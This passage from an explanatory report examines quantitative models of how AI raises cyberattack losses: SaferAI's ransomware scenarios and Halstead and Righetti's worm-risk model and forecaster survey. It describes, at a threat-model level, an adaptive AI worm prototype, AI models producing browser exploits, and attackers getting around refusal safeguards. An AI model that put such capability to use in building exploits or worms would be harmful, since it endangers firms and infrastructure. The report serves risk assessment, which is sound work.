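Better forecasting would help with some of the inputs, such as next year's ransom payments, but less with uplift. Researchers can see which models forecast well, and improve them, by testing them on questions whose answers eventually become known. They get no such feedback on questions about what criminals would do with an imaginary AI. A model could have an excellent record of forecasting elections and share prices and still rely on the same guess as Group A or Group B about whether puzzles resemble real attacks.

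Newer models will also be harder to compare with people, because SaferAI has published the pilot's individual estimates and a summary of the nine experts' arguments. Any model trained since then may have had these in its training data, so if it gave similar answers, it might only be repeating them. A fair comparison would need new human estimates that the researchers kept private until the model had answered.

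## Combining the estimates and reading the results

SaferAI combines the experts' answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box is an uncertain quantity and each arrow means that one quantity depends on another. The top two boxes represent the hardest tasks the attackers' AI can solve on Cybench and on BountyBench. Arrows run from them to the steps of the attack, the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage. A user sets the two benchmark values, and the software calculates a range for the annual loss.

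### One chain of steps

The network calculates the chance of success by multiplying along a chain:

**P(success) = P(step 1 | AI level) × P(step 2 | step 1, AI level) × … × P(last step | step before it, AI level)**

The vertical bar means "given". Each expert estimates how often attackers with a certain AI complete a step after completing the previous one. Experts need to consider only the previous step because every step in the model is necessary, so attackers who reach the fifth step must have completed the first four.

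Treating every step as necessary keeps the number of probabilities manageable. Nine steps that can each succeed or fail have 512 possible combinations of results, so a full description would need 511 probabilities for each level of AI. If any failure ends the attack, nine probabilities are enough. But the network can then calculate little beyond the overall chance of success. For example, it can't show how success at one step changes the odds elsewhere in the chain.

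### Turning ranges into random draws

The software turns each expert's best guess, low and high values, and confidence level into a curve showing how likely each possible value is. The curve peaks at the best guess because studies of expert judgement have found that people tend to report the most likely value rather than the average.

For the chance of completing a step, the software uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve that runs from 0 to 100% and can lean either way. For attackers, attempts and dollars, it uses a PERT distribution, which is a similar curve with a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*. The average of a PERT distribution is:

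**average = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6**

If an expert is 80% confident that between 8 and 30 groups will attack, the curve has to place the other 20% of the probability outside that range. The software therefore searches for limits *a* and *b* that fit, instead of using the expert's low and high values as the limits.

Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values to get an annual loss. SaferAI made 100,000 draws for the simulated experts' version of scenario 5, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium firms.

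Taking all the values in a run from one expert keeps that expert's view intact. Suppose one expert thinks AI will multiply both the number of attackers and their attempts by 1.2, and another thinks it will multiply both by 3. If each run uses one expert, the number of attacks grows by a factor of either 1.44 or 9, and the average is 5.2. If each run instead chose an expert at random for each value, half the runs would combine 1.2 with 3, which neither expert believes, and the average would fall to 4.4.

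This also gives a single unusual estimate a lot of influence over the average. If eight experts expect losses to double and a ninth expects them to rise twentyfold, the average uplift is 4, twice what eight of the nine expect. In the human experts' results for scenario 5, the average uplift lies above the middle half of the simulated values. Rerunning the simulation nine times, leaving out a different expert each time, would show whether one or two people are responsible for the high average.

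### Most likely values and averages

The published baseline of $102 million for scenario 5 comes from multiplying the most likely values together. The average is higher because the ranges are lopsided. The next table applies the PERT formula to each baseline range as a rough illustration.

| Risk factor | Most likely | Approximate average |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 13.5 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 229 |
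| Chance of success | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $918,000 |
| **Annual loss** | **$104 million** | **$162 million** |

The $104 million differs slightly from SaferAI's $102 million because SaferAI rounded the damage down. The chance of success moves in the opposite direction from the other factors because the ranges for several steps extend further below the most likely value than above it. The illustration treats the published low and high values as absolute limits. SaferAI defines them as the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the true limits are wider and the real gap is probably larger.

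### The ransomware scenario with AI

The simulated experts' most likely values give a rough idea of how the small changes at each step add up. At the state-of-the-art level, the nine uncertain steps multiply to:

**0.66 × 0.61 × 0.76 × 0.81 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.93 × 0.91 × 0.82 ≈ 11%**

At the saturated level, they multiply to:

**0.77 × 0.60 × 0.82 × 0.81 × 0.71 × 0.90 × 0.93 × 0.91 × 0.84 ≈ 14%**

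The damage per success is the recovery cost plus the ransom, weighted by the chance that the victim pays. Adding the other factors gives these totals:

| Risk factor | Baseline | State-of-the-art level | Saturated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
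| **Annual loss** | **$104 million** | **$260 million** | **$600 million** |
| **Ratio to baseline** | **1** | **2.5** | **5.8** |

This is only an illustration, and SaferAI does not report these totals. The baseline column contains the modellers' original figures, while the AI columns contain the peaks of curves that the software fitted to five simulated experts' answers. The fitting alone changes some values. Among the four steps SaferAI did not ask about, for example, the most likely value for exfiltration rises from 85% to 91%, and the value for discovery falls from 85% to 81%. Restoring the baseline values for all four would lower the 11.0% to 10.4%.

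SaferAI's own simulation gives very different totals from the same answers.

| Simulated result | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, state-of-the-art level | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Chance of success, saturated level | 1.3% | 4.4% | 18% |
| Annual loss, state-of-the-art level | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Annual loss, saturated level | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

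The most likely chance of success is 1.6% instead of 11% because the simulation rarely draws a value near the peak for all nine steps at once, and a low value at any step lowers the product.

The $103 million AI-assisted loss isn't directly comparable with the published baseline of $102 million, because the baseline was calculated by multiplying peak values, while the $103 million is the peak of a simulated product. Calculated the same way as the baseline, the AI-assisted loss is $260 million, so the similar figures don't mean that the AI of October 2025 had no effect. The average AI-assisted loss is also well above $103 million, because the upper end of the range is so high. If the losses followed a lognormal distribution, a common lopsided curve, with the same 5th and 95th percentiles, the average would be about $450 million.

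SaferAI avoids this mismatch in its main results by dividing the average loss with AI by the average baseline loss. Its post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports medians for the human experts' version of the same scenario, so combining the post's dollar figures with the averages would be misleading.

The human experts' answers increase the total far more than the simulated experts' answers do, in some cases by more than ten times as much. Multiplying the estimates compounds the gaps between the two groups, which were widest for counts and damages. None of the nine people has confirmed that they believe the total their answers imply. SaferAI's researchers say they would like to ask experts for the total as well and use it to correct the detailed model, but they have lacked the time and money. Human estimates for this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

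### Results for the nine scenarios

At the state-of-the-art level, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. They fell in scenario 6, ransomware attacks on larger firms, and in scenario 9, espionage by a leading state. Losses were higher at the saturated level than at the state-of-the-art level. All of these results come from the simulated experts.

Scenario 1, phishing by amateurs, had the largest increase at the state-of-the-art level. The simulated experts reasoned that AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients. Neither benchmark tests those skills, so this result depends mostly on the language model's prior knowledge of phishing. In scenario 8, the attack on a large power company, the simulated experts thought that current AI could not meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits but AI at the saturated level probably could. SaferAI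 found no clear relationship between the attackers' operational capacity and the size of the uplift.

The modellers distinguish three kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift is the chance of success with AI divided by the baseline chance. Volume uplift is the total number of attempts with AI divided by the baseline number:

**volume uplift = (attackers × attempts with AI) ÷ (attackers × attempts without AI)**

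In the ransomware illustration, efficacy uplift is 1.7 and volume uplift is 1.3 at the state-of-the-art level, and both are about 2.2 at the saturated level. The distinction between efficacy and volume matters to defenders because a company facing more attacks of the same quality needs more staff to handle alarms, while one facing better attacks may need different defences.

At the state-of-the-art level, the chance of success rose in seven scenarios and losses rose in seven, but not the same seven. In scenario 2, where small groups use bought passwords to break in and steal data, the chance of success fell but losses rose, and volume uplift was among the largest. In scenario 6, the chance of success rose but losses fell, partly because the simulated experts expected smaller ransoms.

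Target uplift means AI lets attackers move up to larger, richer and possibly better-defended victims. SaferAI has no formula for it, but looked for signs of it in the two pairs of scenarios that differ mainly in victim size.

| Attack | Number of attackers | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | Rose for small firms, hardly changed for large ones | Rose a lot for small firms, modestly for large ones |
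| Sabotage of power companies | Rose more for large companies | Rose more for small companies |

The ransomware results show no clear target uplift, and the sabotage results point in both directions. The comparison is also indirect, because the models in each pair are separate. If a gang stopped attacking small firms and moved to large ones, the software would not move it from the first model to the second. A direct test would be to ask experts how the same group would divide its attempts between small and large victims at each level of AI.

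### Dividing up the uplift

When several factors rise at once, the share of the increase in losses attributed to each one depends on the order in which the modeller counts them. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and triples their chance of success, which raises annual losses from $10 million to $60 million. If the modeller counts the extra attackers first, they add $10 million and the higher success rate adds $40 million. If the modeller counts the higher success rate first, it adds $20 million and the extra attackers add $30 million.

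Shapley attribution, a method from game theory, deals with this by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order. SaferAI applies it to the logarithm of the loss. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the order no longer matters, and each factor's share is simply:

**share = logarithm of the factor's ratio ÷ sum of the logarithms of all the ratios, ignoring minus signs**

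In the example, the logarithms of 2 and 3 are 0.69 and 1.10, so the extra attackers account for 39% of the uplift and the better attacks for 61%. Applying the formula to the ransomware illustration gives the following shares. Those at the saturated level do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Risk factor | State-of-the-art level | Saturated level |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 20% | 34% |
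| Attempts per attacker | 8% | 13% |
| Chance of success | 59% | 45% |
| Damage per success | 13% | 9% |

No single factor dominates across SaferAI's nine scenarios, and the same factor can account for most of the change in one scenario and very little in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts thought that more attacks would attract more police attention and require more infrastructure.

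The shares don't measure the size of the uplift, so a scenario in which AI hardly changed losses could have shares as large as one in which losses rose tenfold. They are also harder to interpret when a factor falls. If AI multiplied one factor by 1.5 and another by 0.8, losses would rise by 20%, but the shares would be 65% and −35%.

SaferAI also divided the change in the chance of success among the steps of the attack. The five tactics with the most influence were initial access, execution, privilege escalation, lateral movement and impact. In scenario 5, these are the same five that SaferAI asked experts about. The steps it left out because of their high baselines had little chance of ranking as important, so the finding is partly a result of how SaferAI selected the steps.

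In the human experts' answers for scenario 5, most of the rise in the chance of success at the state-of-the-art level comes from privilege escalation. The simulated experts' most likely values rise more for execution (from 50% to 61%) than for privilege escalation (from 70% to 76%). A security team would therefore get different advice from the two groups about which step to strengthen defenses against.

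When two steps are close in difficulty, their ranking in the model also depends on how a modeller summarises the range of estimates for each. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* reports that, without AI, attackers fail more often at privilege escalation than at lateral movement, and that state-of-the-art AI reverses the order. But the baseline's most likely success rates are 70% for privilege escalation and 65% for lateral movement, which already makes lateral movement the harder step. The average for privilege escalation can still be the lower of the two because its range extends down to 25%.

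### Why losses fell in two scenarios

One of SaferAI's two reasons for the lower losses in scenarios 6 and 9 is that the simulated experts predicted that current AI might hinder or mislead skilled attackers. This could happen for a while in the real world, since people who adopt a new tool sometimes lose time on it before they learn its limits. But a state agency that found its AI unhelpful could stop using it and return to the baseline. The simulated experts also predicted that a leading state could probably keep such problems small.

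The other reason is a flaw in the estimates. The baseline ranges are often wide, with a long upper end, and the simulated experts were supposed to account for that uncertainty. Instead, they often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which removed the high values that had been raising the average.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10, with a range of 1 to 40, and a simulated expert estimates that with AI the number is most likely 11, with a range of 8 to 15.

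| | Lowest | Most likely | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1 | 10 | 40 | 13.5 |
| With AI | 8 | 11 | 15 | 11.2 |

The expert thinks that AI will attract more attackers, but the average falls by 17%. If all four factors fell by that much, the expected loss would fall by more than half. In scenario 9, all four factors fell at the state-of-the-art level. The human reviewer who checked the simulated values could easily have missed the problem, because 11 groups with a range of 8 to 15 looks reasonable on its own.

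The narrow ranges are probably the main cause of the apparent decreases, though SaferAI has not separated the two effects. The same flaw lowered individual factors in scenarios 2, 3 and 4, but increases in other factors outweighed those reductions. The published increases in those scenarios are therefore probably too small.

One remedy would be to ask experts for the ratio of the new value to the baseline instead of the new value itself. An expert who expects AI to raise the number of attackers by 10% would say 1.1, with a range around it, and the software would multiply each baseline draw by a draw from that range. Uncertainty about the number of attackers would then affect both totals equally and could not make a helpful AI appear harmful.

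### What the simulation leaves out

SaferAI calls its results illustrative and says that nobody should use the exact numbers for decisions without further validation. It considers them more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks deserve attention first. That is reasonable advice, but a model that can get the direction of AI's effect wrong in two of nine scenarios could also rank the other seven in the wrong order.

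Murray and colleagues discuss a related problem in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims and each is 95% certain, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. They accept that their own method has some of the same problem, but believe that giving every estimate a range and running simulations still lets them make confident statements about the total. Simulation carries the experts' stated uncertainty through to the total, but it doesn't include uncertainty about whether the modellers multiplied the right quantities.

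### Partial success and repeated attempts

Treating every step as necessary distorts the uplift as well as the baseline. The model for scenario 5 counts no loss when a gang encrypts a firm's computers but steals nothing. An AI that made collection and exfiltration certain to succeed would therefore raise the modelled loss by 31%. Most of that damage would have happened anyway, so the model overstates the harm AI would add at these two steps.

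The model also doesn't account for how well an attacker carries out a step. A gang that breaks in without leaving traces and one that sets off an alarm but keeps going both count as having completed initial access. SaferAI suggests including such differences in later versions, because a clumsy early step can lower the chances of success at a later one.

Attackers can often use a tactic several times in one attack. They may have to move between computers five times, for example, but SaferAI asks for a single probability that covers all five moves. If the moves are independent, an overall chance of 65% means that each one succeeds about 92% of the time. An AI that raised the chance for each move to 96% would raise the overall chance to 82%. An expert who thought of only one move might add those four percentage points to the overall 65% and answer 69%.

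The moves may not be independent, since a method that works on one computer will often work on the next. In that case, most of the difficulty is in the first move, and help with later ones matters less. Each expert has to weigh all this mentally, and the final number doesn't show how they did it.

Failed attempts cause a similar problem. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of running malicious software without being stopped. Three independent tries would raise the chance of at least one success to 87.5%. Unless the first failure alerts the defenders, an AI could make those extra tries fast and easy without improving any one of them. The experts should include retries in their answers, but the benchmark question focuses them on how hard a task the AI can solve.

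The modelled attack also ends as soon as one tactic fails, although SaferAI can combine alternative techniques within a tactic. Real attackers who can't gain administrator rights on one computer may find another where they don't need them. Including such workarounds would raise the chance of success both with and without AI, so it could raise or lower the uplift.

### Shared causes

Some firms are bad at security in general, so attackers who get past the first defence at such a firm will probably get past the next one too. Multiplying the separate probabilities of getting past each defence can badly underestimate the attackers' chance of success unless the experts take this into account.

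Suppose half of all firms are weak and half are strong, and attackers get through each step of an attack 90% of the time at weak firms and 10% of the time at strong ones. A five-step attack then succeeds about 30% of the time overall, because attackers get through all five steps at 59% of the weak firms and almost none of the strong ones. Multiplying the average chance for each step, 50%, across the five steps gives only 3%.

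SaferAI's chain can handle this in principle, because each question is about attackers who have already completed the previous step, and most of the firms where they succeeded are weak. In the example, the right answer for the second step is 82%, and it gets closer to 90% at each later step. But an expert who pictures a typical firm, without noticing that earlier success changes which firms are left, will keep answering 50%.

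Once the software has picked an expert and a level of AI, it draws the four main factors independently: the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* calls this independence the most notable of its statistical simplifications. If attackers who make more attempts also choose easier victims, the model does not capture that link. It also leaves out any tendency for the number of attacks to rise when each one pays more, which a critic raised in the discussion below the post.

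SaferAI's researchers replied that they could add such links with copulas, which are functions that join separate distributions so that their values tend to rise and fall together. Each link would need another number, which the experts would have to estimate. The researchers are not sure that a badly estimated link would be better than none. A simpler check would be to run the model with no link and then with a strong one. If the uplift hardly changed, the missing number would not matter much.

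### A range for the average loss

For scenario 5 at the state-of-the-art level, the 95th percentile is $1.7 billion, so there is a 5% chance, according to the simulated experts, that the average annual loss is above that amount. This is different from the chance of losing that much in a given year.

In this scenario, luck makes little difference from year to year. With 12 groups, 215 attempts each and an 11% chance of success, about 284 attempts would succeed in a typical year. If the attempts were independent, the number would usually be between 250 and 315. The top of SaferAI's range is nearly 200 times the bottom, so almost all of the width comes from uncertainty about the values of the factors.

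Actual damage could still vary much more from year to year than this. If criminals discovered a flaw in widely used software, every group might have an exceptional year at once. A second stage of simulation could include this variation. For each possible average, it would draw a number of successful attacks and a separate loss for each victim, and it would occasionally add a year with a widespread flaw. Murray and colleagues would need this stage to estimate the probability that damage in a given year will exceed a certain amount.

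The same distinction applies to SaferAI's results. In nearly all the scenarios, the curves become wider and flatter as the AI improves, which shows that the experts are less sure about the average. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution. SaferAI interprets the wider curves as a rise in tail risk, but they don't show that extreme years become more common.

SaferAI also measured how much the range would change if the modellers knew one factor exactly, and found that all four factors contribute about equally to the uncertainty. This holds even for scenario 5, where the number of attackers has the widest range of any single input in the baseline, because the chance of success combines the uncertainty of nine steps. At the state-of-the-art level, the top of the simulated range for the chance of success is 34 times the bottom, compared with 16 times for the number of attackers. A better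 count of ransomware gangs would therefore still leave the total very uncertain.

### Rare, very large losses

The PERT distribution has a maximum value that the simulation can never exceed. SaferAI chose distributions with limits so that the simulation would not draw impossible values, such as a negative number of attackers or a 120% chance of success. For damage, however, an upper limit can exclude losses that are very rare but possible.

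Suppose that one in 1,000 successful attacks in scenario 5 spread from the victim to its customers and suppliers and caused $1 billion of damage. With 128 successful attacks a year, this would happen about once every eight years. It would raise the average damage per successful attack from $815,000 to about $1.8 million, more than doubling the expected loss. An expert could leave out this outcome and still give a correct 90% range for the damage from a single successful attack, because it occurs in only 0.1% of them.

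The experts were supposed to estimate average damage, which should include such cases. SaferAI doubts that people can do this by intuition. It also acknowledges that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, meaning that extreme losses are rare but large enough to make up much of the average. SaferAI recommends estimating the tail separately instead of relying on experts to allow for it. Halstead and Righetti did this in their model of data-destroying worms.

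## Modelling one catastrophic attack: computer worms

Data-damaging worms wipe, encrypt or corrupt files as they spread. Major ones are so rare that a modeller can't count attempts per year, as SaferAI did for ransomware. Halstead and Righetti therefore built a simpler model with three parts, which they estimated separately for each of RAND's five levels of attacker:

**expected damage = capability × willingness × damage**

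Capability is the probability that an attacker at that level could build and release such a worm within a year. Willingness is the probability that at least one attacker at that level would release it if able to. Damage is the economic cost of the attack.

The model covers only the first major worm of the year. That attack might push companies to fix their systems, or it might inspire imitators, and Halstead and Righetti saw no good way to estimate which effect would be larger.

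### WannaCry and NotPetya

Most of the evidence comes from two attacks in 2017. That April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many users had not installed it. North Korea used EternalBlue in the WannaCry worm in May, and Russia used it in NotPetya in June. Halstead and Righetti treat the leak as a natural experiment, in which states that already had a motive suddenly received a powerful tool for free.

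Both worms could have done far more damage. WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours before a security researcher triggered a kill switch in its code that prevented most of the harm. NotPetya infected about 670,000, but three-quarters of them were in Ukraine, because Russia had designed it to hit Ukrainian organisations.

Halstead and Righetti base their estimate of NotPetya's cost mainly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues. The study found $1.8 billion of losses at eight large firms outside Ukraine and another $7.3 billion of lost profit among those firms' customers, which it compared with similar companies. The total may be too high, because rivals probably picked up some of the lost sales, or too low, because it leaves out governments and every company in Ukraine. A cruder calculation based on a Ukrainian minister's claim gives only $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti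 suggest, with less confidence, that WannaCry cost $1–4 billion.

They then estimated what a worst-case version of either worm would have cost.

| Method | Estimated damage |
|---|---|
| Let WannaCry keep growing at the same rate for 2 to 13 more hours | $6 billion to over $3 trillion |
| Apply NotPetya's claimed share of Ukraine's GDP to the whole world | $408 billion |
| Replace the same share of the world's computers as NotPetya destroyed in Ukraine | $25 billion |
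| Use worm scenarios published by the insurer Lloyd's | $85–193 billion |

The third figure seems to contain an error, since its stated inputs, 100 million computers at $500 each, come to $50 billion. Halstead and Righetti discount the largest figures because defenders would respond and because damage probably grows more slowly than infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have had to close, so losing the rest does less additional damage. Defences have also improved since 2017. They settle on $150 billion as a rough upper limit for a worm released today.

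The lower limit is $10 billion in their chapter on damage but $1 billion in the chapter that calculates the results. Using the smaller figure lowers the range's midpoint on a logarithmic scale from about $39 billion to $12 billion, which changes any estimate that depends on the midpoint by a factor of three.

### Elite exploits as the bottleneck

Halstead and Righetti argue that one task keeps most attackers from releasing such a worm, which is developing what they call an elite exploit. They define it as an exploit with four features:

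- It works without the victim clicking or opening anything.
- It lets the attacker run programs on the victim's computer from a distance.
- It gives the attacker an administrator's powers or more.
- It works on more than 10 million systems.

The NSA reportedly spent nearly a year finding the flaw behind EternalBlue and writing the exploit, while criminals sell ready-made software for encrypting or wiping files for about $1,000. Brokers pay $1–7 million for an elite exploit. If lone hackers could produce them, the supply would grow so large that the price would collapse. Halstead and Righetti also had an AI system sort 287 previously unknown flaws that attackers had exploited since 2020. It identified about nine elite exploits, none developed by a lone criminal, though nobody outside the project has checked the sorting.

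The rest of the worm isn't easy to write either. Once the Shadow Brokers had published EternalBlue, any hacker could download it, yet no lone hacker or criminal gang released a comparable worm before most users had installed the fix. State hackers wrote WannaCry, and its code still contained serious errors. If AI could write elite exploits but not the rest of the worm, many attackers would still fail. Halstead and Righetti think an AI that was good at writing exploits would probably be good at writing the rest too, because both depend on general programming ability.

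A worm also may not need an elite exploit. Attackers might combine several weaker ones, or use a worm that changes its methods as it spreads, a type that the model leaves out. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a prototype of such an adaptive worm. It spreads through a network of servers, workstations and smart devices, and runs its own AI on the machines it infects. The researchers built it in an isolated virtual environment, according to Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads*, so it is evidence about feasibility, not likely damage. If such worms work outside the laboratory, a company that tests only for elite exploits could miss the danger.

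### One estimate, step by step

The next table uses Halstead and Righetti's own median estimates for a world without further improvements in AI. They split capability into developing an elite exploit and doing everything else, so the last column is the product of the three before it.

| Level | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest | Willing | Chance of an attack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
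| OC1, hobbyist | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| OC2, lone professional | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| OC3, criminal group | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| OC4, state such as North Korea | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| OC5, leading state | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

Willingness is high at the bottom of the table because, among so many hobbyists and lone professionals, at least one would probably want to cause havoc. Between 1998 and 2005, such people released perhaps four to nine destructive worms. Gangs and states have more to lose. The Ukrainian criminals behind Conficker, which infected about 10 million computers in 2008, never used it for a major attack because it had attracted too much attention. North Korea collected only about $250,000 from WannaCry but later stole up to $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange.

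Adding the five chances would double-count years in which attackers at more than one level strike. The model instead multiplies the chances that each level does *not* attack and subtracts the result from 1:

**1 − (1 × 0.99993 × 0.9992 × 0.987 × 0.9715) ≈ 4.2%**

The expected loss is about $420 million a year if the worm causes $10 billion of damage, and $6.3 billion a year if it causes $150 billion. For comparison, the two attacks between 2009 and 2025 imply a chance of about 13% a year and average damage on the order of $1 billion a year.

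Halstead and Righetti then suppose that a study at the end of 2025 had found that the best AI enabled 25% of OC2 hackers to develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. If nothing else in the table changes, the chance of an attack from that level becomes:

**25% × 8% × 85% = 1.7%**

The total rises from 4.2% to 5.8%, which adds between $160 million and $2.4 billion to the expected annual loss. But if the AI also did the rest of the work, the 8% would become 100%, the chance from that level would be 21%, and the total would be about 25%. The added loss would then be between $2 billion and $30 billion. Most of the uplift from lone hackers therefore depends on whether AI helps with the tasks assumed not to be the bottleneck.

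Halstead and Righetti also account for AI's help to attackers at other levels. Using their own estimates and those of the people they surveyed, they conclude that the assumed ability would add roughly $1–10 billion a year, with wide ranges. The calculation assumes defenders don't benefit from the same AI.

The formula probably understates the risk from lone hackers. For simplicity, it assumes that everyone at a level is equally capable, so if 25% of hackers have a skill, it treats this as a 25% chance that they all have it. Suppose ten lone hackers want to release a worm, and each independently has a 2% chance of having both sets of skills (25% × 8%). The chance that at least one of them can do it is 18%, but the formula never gives more than 2%, however many hackers want to try. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better.

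### The survey

Halstead and Righetti ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. Of the 33 people invited, 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts responded in July and August 2025, though two of the experts answered only a shorter version. Thirteen superforecasters and four experts answered a second round in December 2025 and January 2026. Participants received about $700 each on average and a 16-page summary of the evidence that left out Halstead and Righetti's own estimates. They did not discuss their answers with one another.

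The first round covered capability and willingness over three months, the total risk, and the effects of different ways of releasing AI. The second covered only capability and willingness, over 12 months. The expert medians for capability and willingness therefore come from four people. The experts were a convenience sample, and some had commented on drafts of the research.

The groups agreed that elite exploits are harder to develop than the rest of a worm and that leading states can already develop them. They disagreed widely about who would use one.

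| Median estimate of willingness | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC3, criminal group | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| OC4, state such as North Korea | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| OC5, leading state | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Without better AI, the same formula gives a yearly chance of attack of about 38% using the experts' median answers and 26% using the superforecasters', compared with 4% for Halstead and Righetti. These figures are approximate because they multiply medians, whereas the published results come from simulations that use the full ranges. Leading states account for most of the experts' risk, while criminal groups and states like North Korea account for most of the superforecasters'.

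Experts within each group disagreed just as much. Some experts gave states at OC4 a 1–5% chance of being able to develop an elite exploit, and several others put it above 50%. Where the evidence was ambiguous, Halstead and Righetti moved their own capability estimates towards the survey answers, so agreement between those estimates and the survey isn't independent confirmation.

### Asking for the total directly

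Unlike SaferAI, Halstead and Righetti also asked for the total risk itself. The baseline percentages below are worked out from the increases they report.

| Median forecast for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least one worm causing $10 billion or more, baseline | About 12% | About 5% |
| The same, with the assumed AI | 41% | 15% |
| Total expected damage from worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
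| The same, with the assumed AI | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The chance of a worm causing $10 billion in damage roughly tripled in both groups, and expected damage rose two- to fivefold. These ratios are more believable than the dollar amounts. Halstead and Righetti find the baseline totals implausible because those totals are about ten times the historical average.

Difficulty estimating very small probabilities may explain part of the excess. The researchers asked respondents how likely various amounts of damage were, multiplied each amount by its probability and added the results. Respondents could then adjust the total. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance to damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If $5 trillion is typical of that range, this answer contributes $5 billion, half of the $10 billion baseline. Few people can tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.02%, but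 the difference changes the total by $4 billion a year.

All these forecasts assumed that anyone could download the AI and that it had no safeguards. The researchers also asked about two alternative policies. In one, companies keep control of the AI and train it to refuse requests for exploits. In the other, vetted defenders get an unrestricted version four months before everyone else. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought each policy would reduce the chance of a $10 billion worm, but respondents differed greatly over how much, and some expected little effect.

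Many thought refusals would mainly stop hobbyists and lone professionals, while stronger groups would get around them or steal the system. Others doubted that four months would be long enough to fix so many flaws, or thought that releasing the system afterwards would cancel most of the benefit. Part of this disagreement probably follows from the earlier one, since people who expect the attack to come from a state would see little benefit in a safeguard that stops only lone hackers.

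### One attack or nine

GovAI's model addresses tail risk more directly than SaferAI's does. GovAI starts from the most damaging worms on record, estimates how much worse they could have been, and includes losses of up to $150 billion. SaferAI relies on its experts to allow for such losses when they estimate average damage. But GovAI's upper limit is still a judgement, and its model excludes the multi-trillion-dollar outcomes that some survey respondents thought possible.

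This focus leaves little data to work with. SaferAI could check its ransomware baseline against thousands of attacks and traceable payments. Two worms in 16 years are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to nearly 40% a year. Both worms used exploits from the same leak, so they provide even less information than two independent events would.

Neither design is expensive by the standards of safety research. Paying the 21 people in GovAI's first round $700 each would have cost about $15,000, compared with the $10,000 SaferAI spent on human estimates for one scenario. GovAI asked for fewer numbers and put more of its effort into historical research. Halstead and Righetti argue that simple models often forecast as well as complex ones when data are sparse, and make it easier to see which assumption drives the result. In their own model, a reader can see within minutes how much the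 result depends on the 8%.

GovAI's condition describes what people can do with AI, which is much closer to real harm than solving a Cybench puzzle. But testing whether a system meets it would take months of skilled work from many participants, and would produce dangerous exploits if they succeeded. The survey also covered only one level of ability, whereas SaferAI has estimates for several benchmark levels. A company that found that its system helped 5% of hackers would have to guess how the respondents' answers would change.

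A single scenario also can't show whether worms matter more than other uses of the same AI. Spies want elite exploits too, but GovAI's total excludes espionage. The worm model could be a tenth scenario alongside SaferAI's nine, since both groups use RAND's scale. But someone would first have to align the baselines, because SaferAI's assumes almost no useful AI and GovAI's assumes that AI stops improving.

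### Have 2026 systems reached the assumed ability?

At the time of the survey, AI was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times with the same flaws. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview had produced an exploit with three of the four elite features. The exploit lacked the fourth because it worked only on FreeBSD, an operating system with relatively few users.

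Halstead and Righetti concluded that a freely downloadable system as capable as Mythos Preview might meet their condition, but they did not think it had been met, because Anthropic had restricted access to about 150 vetted organisations. OpenAI's decision in September to place Astra at its Critical threshold makes it likely that AI now has the technical ability. An AI that doesn't need a person to guide each step could probably help far more than a quarter of lone professionals. But the damage estimates also assume unrestricted access, which neither company has offered.

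In the survey, the median expert expected AI to reach the assumed ability in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029 or 2030 (the report gives both dates for each group). Those forecasts now look several years too late.

The forecasts of worm attacks in 2026 are much harder to judge. One set assumed that AI would stop improving, which it did not, and the other assumed a study result that nobody had obtained by the end of 2025. Even without those conditions, one year's outcome would be weak evidence. The lowest of the four median forecasts implies a 95% chance of a year with no $10 billion worm, and the highest implies 59%, so such a year would only slightly favour the lowest. If a large worm attack did occur, it could take years to establish whether the damage had passed $10 billion. Crosignani and colleagues published their estimate for NotPetya six years after the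 attack.

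## Adjusting for safeguards, defenders and attackers' responses

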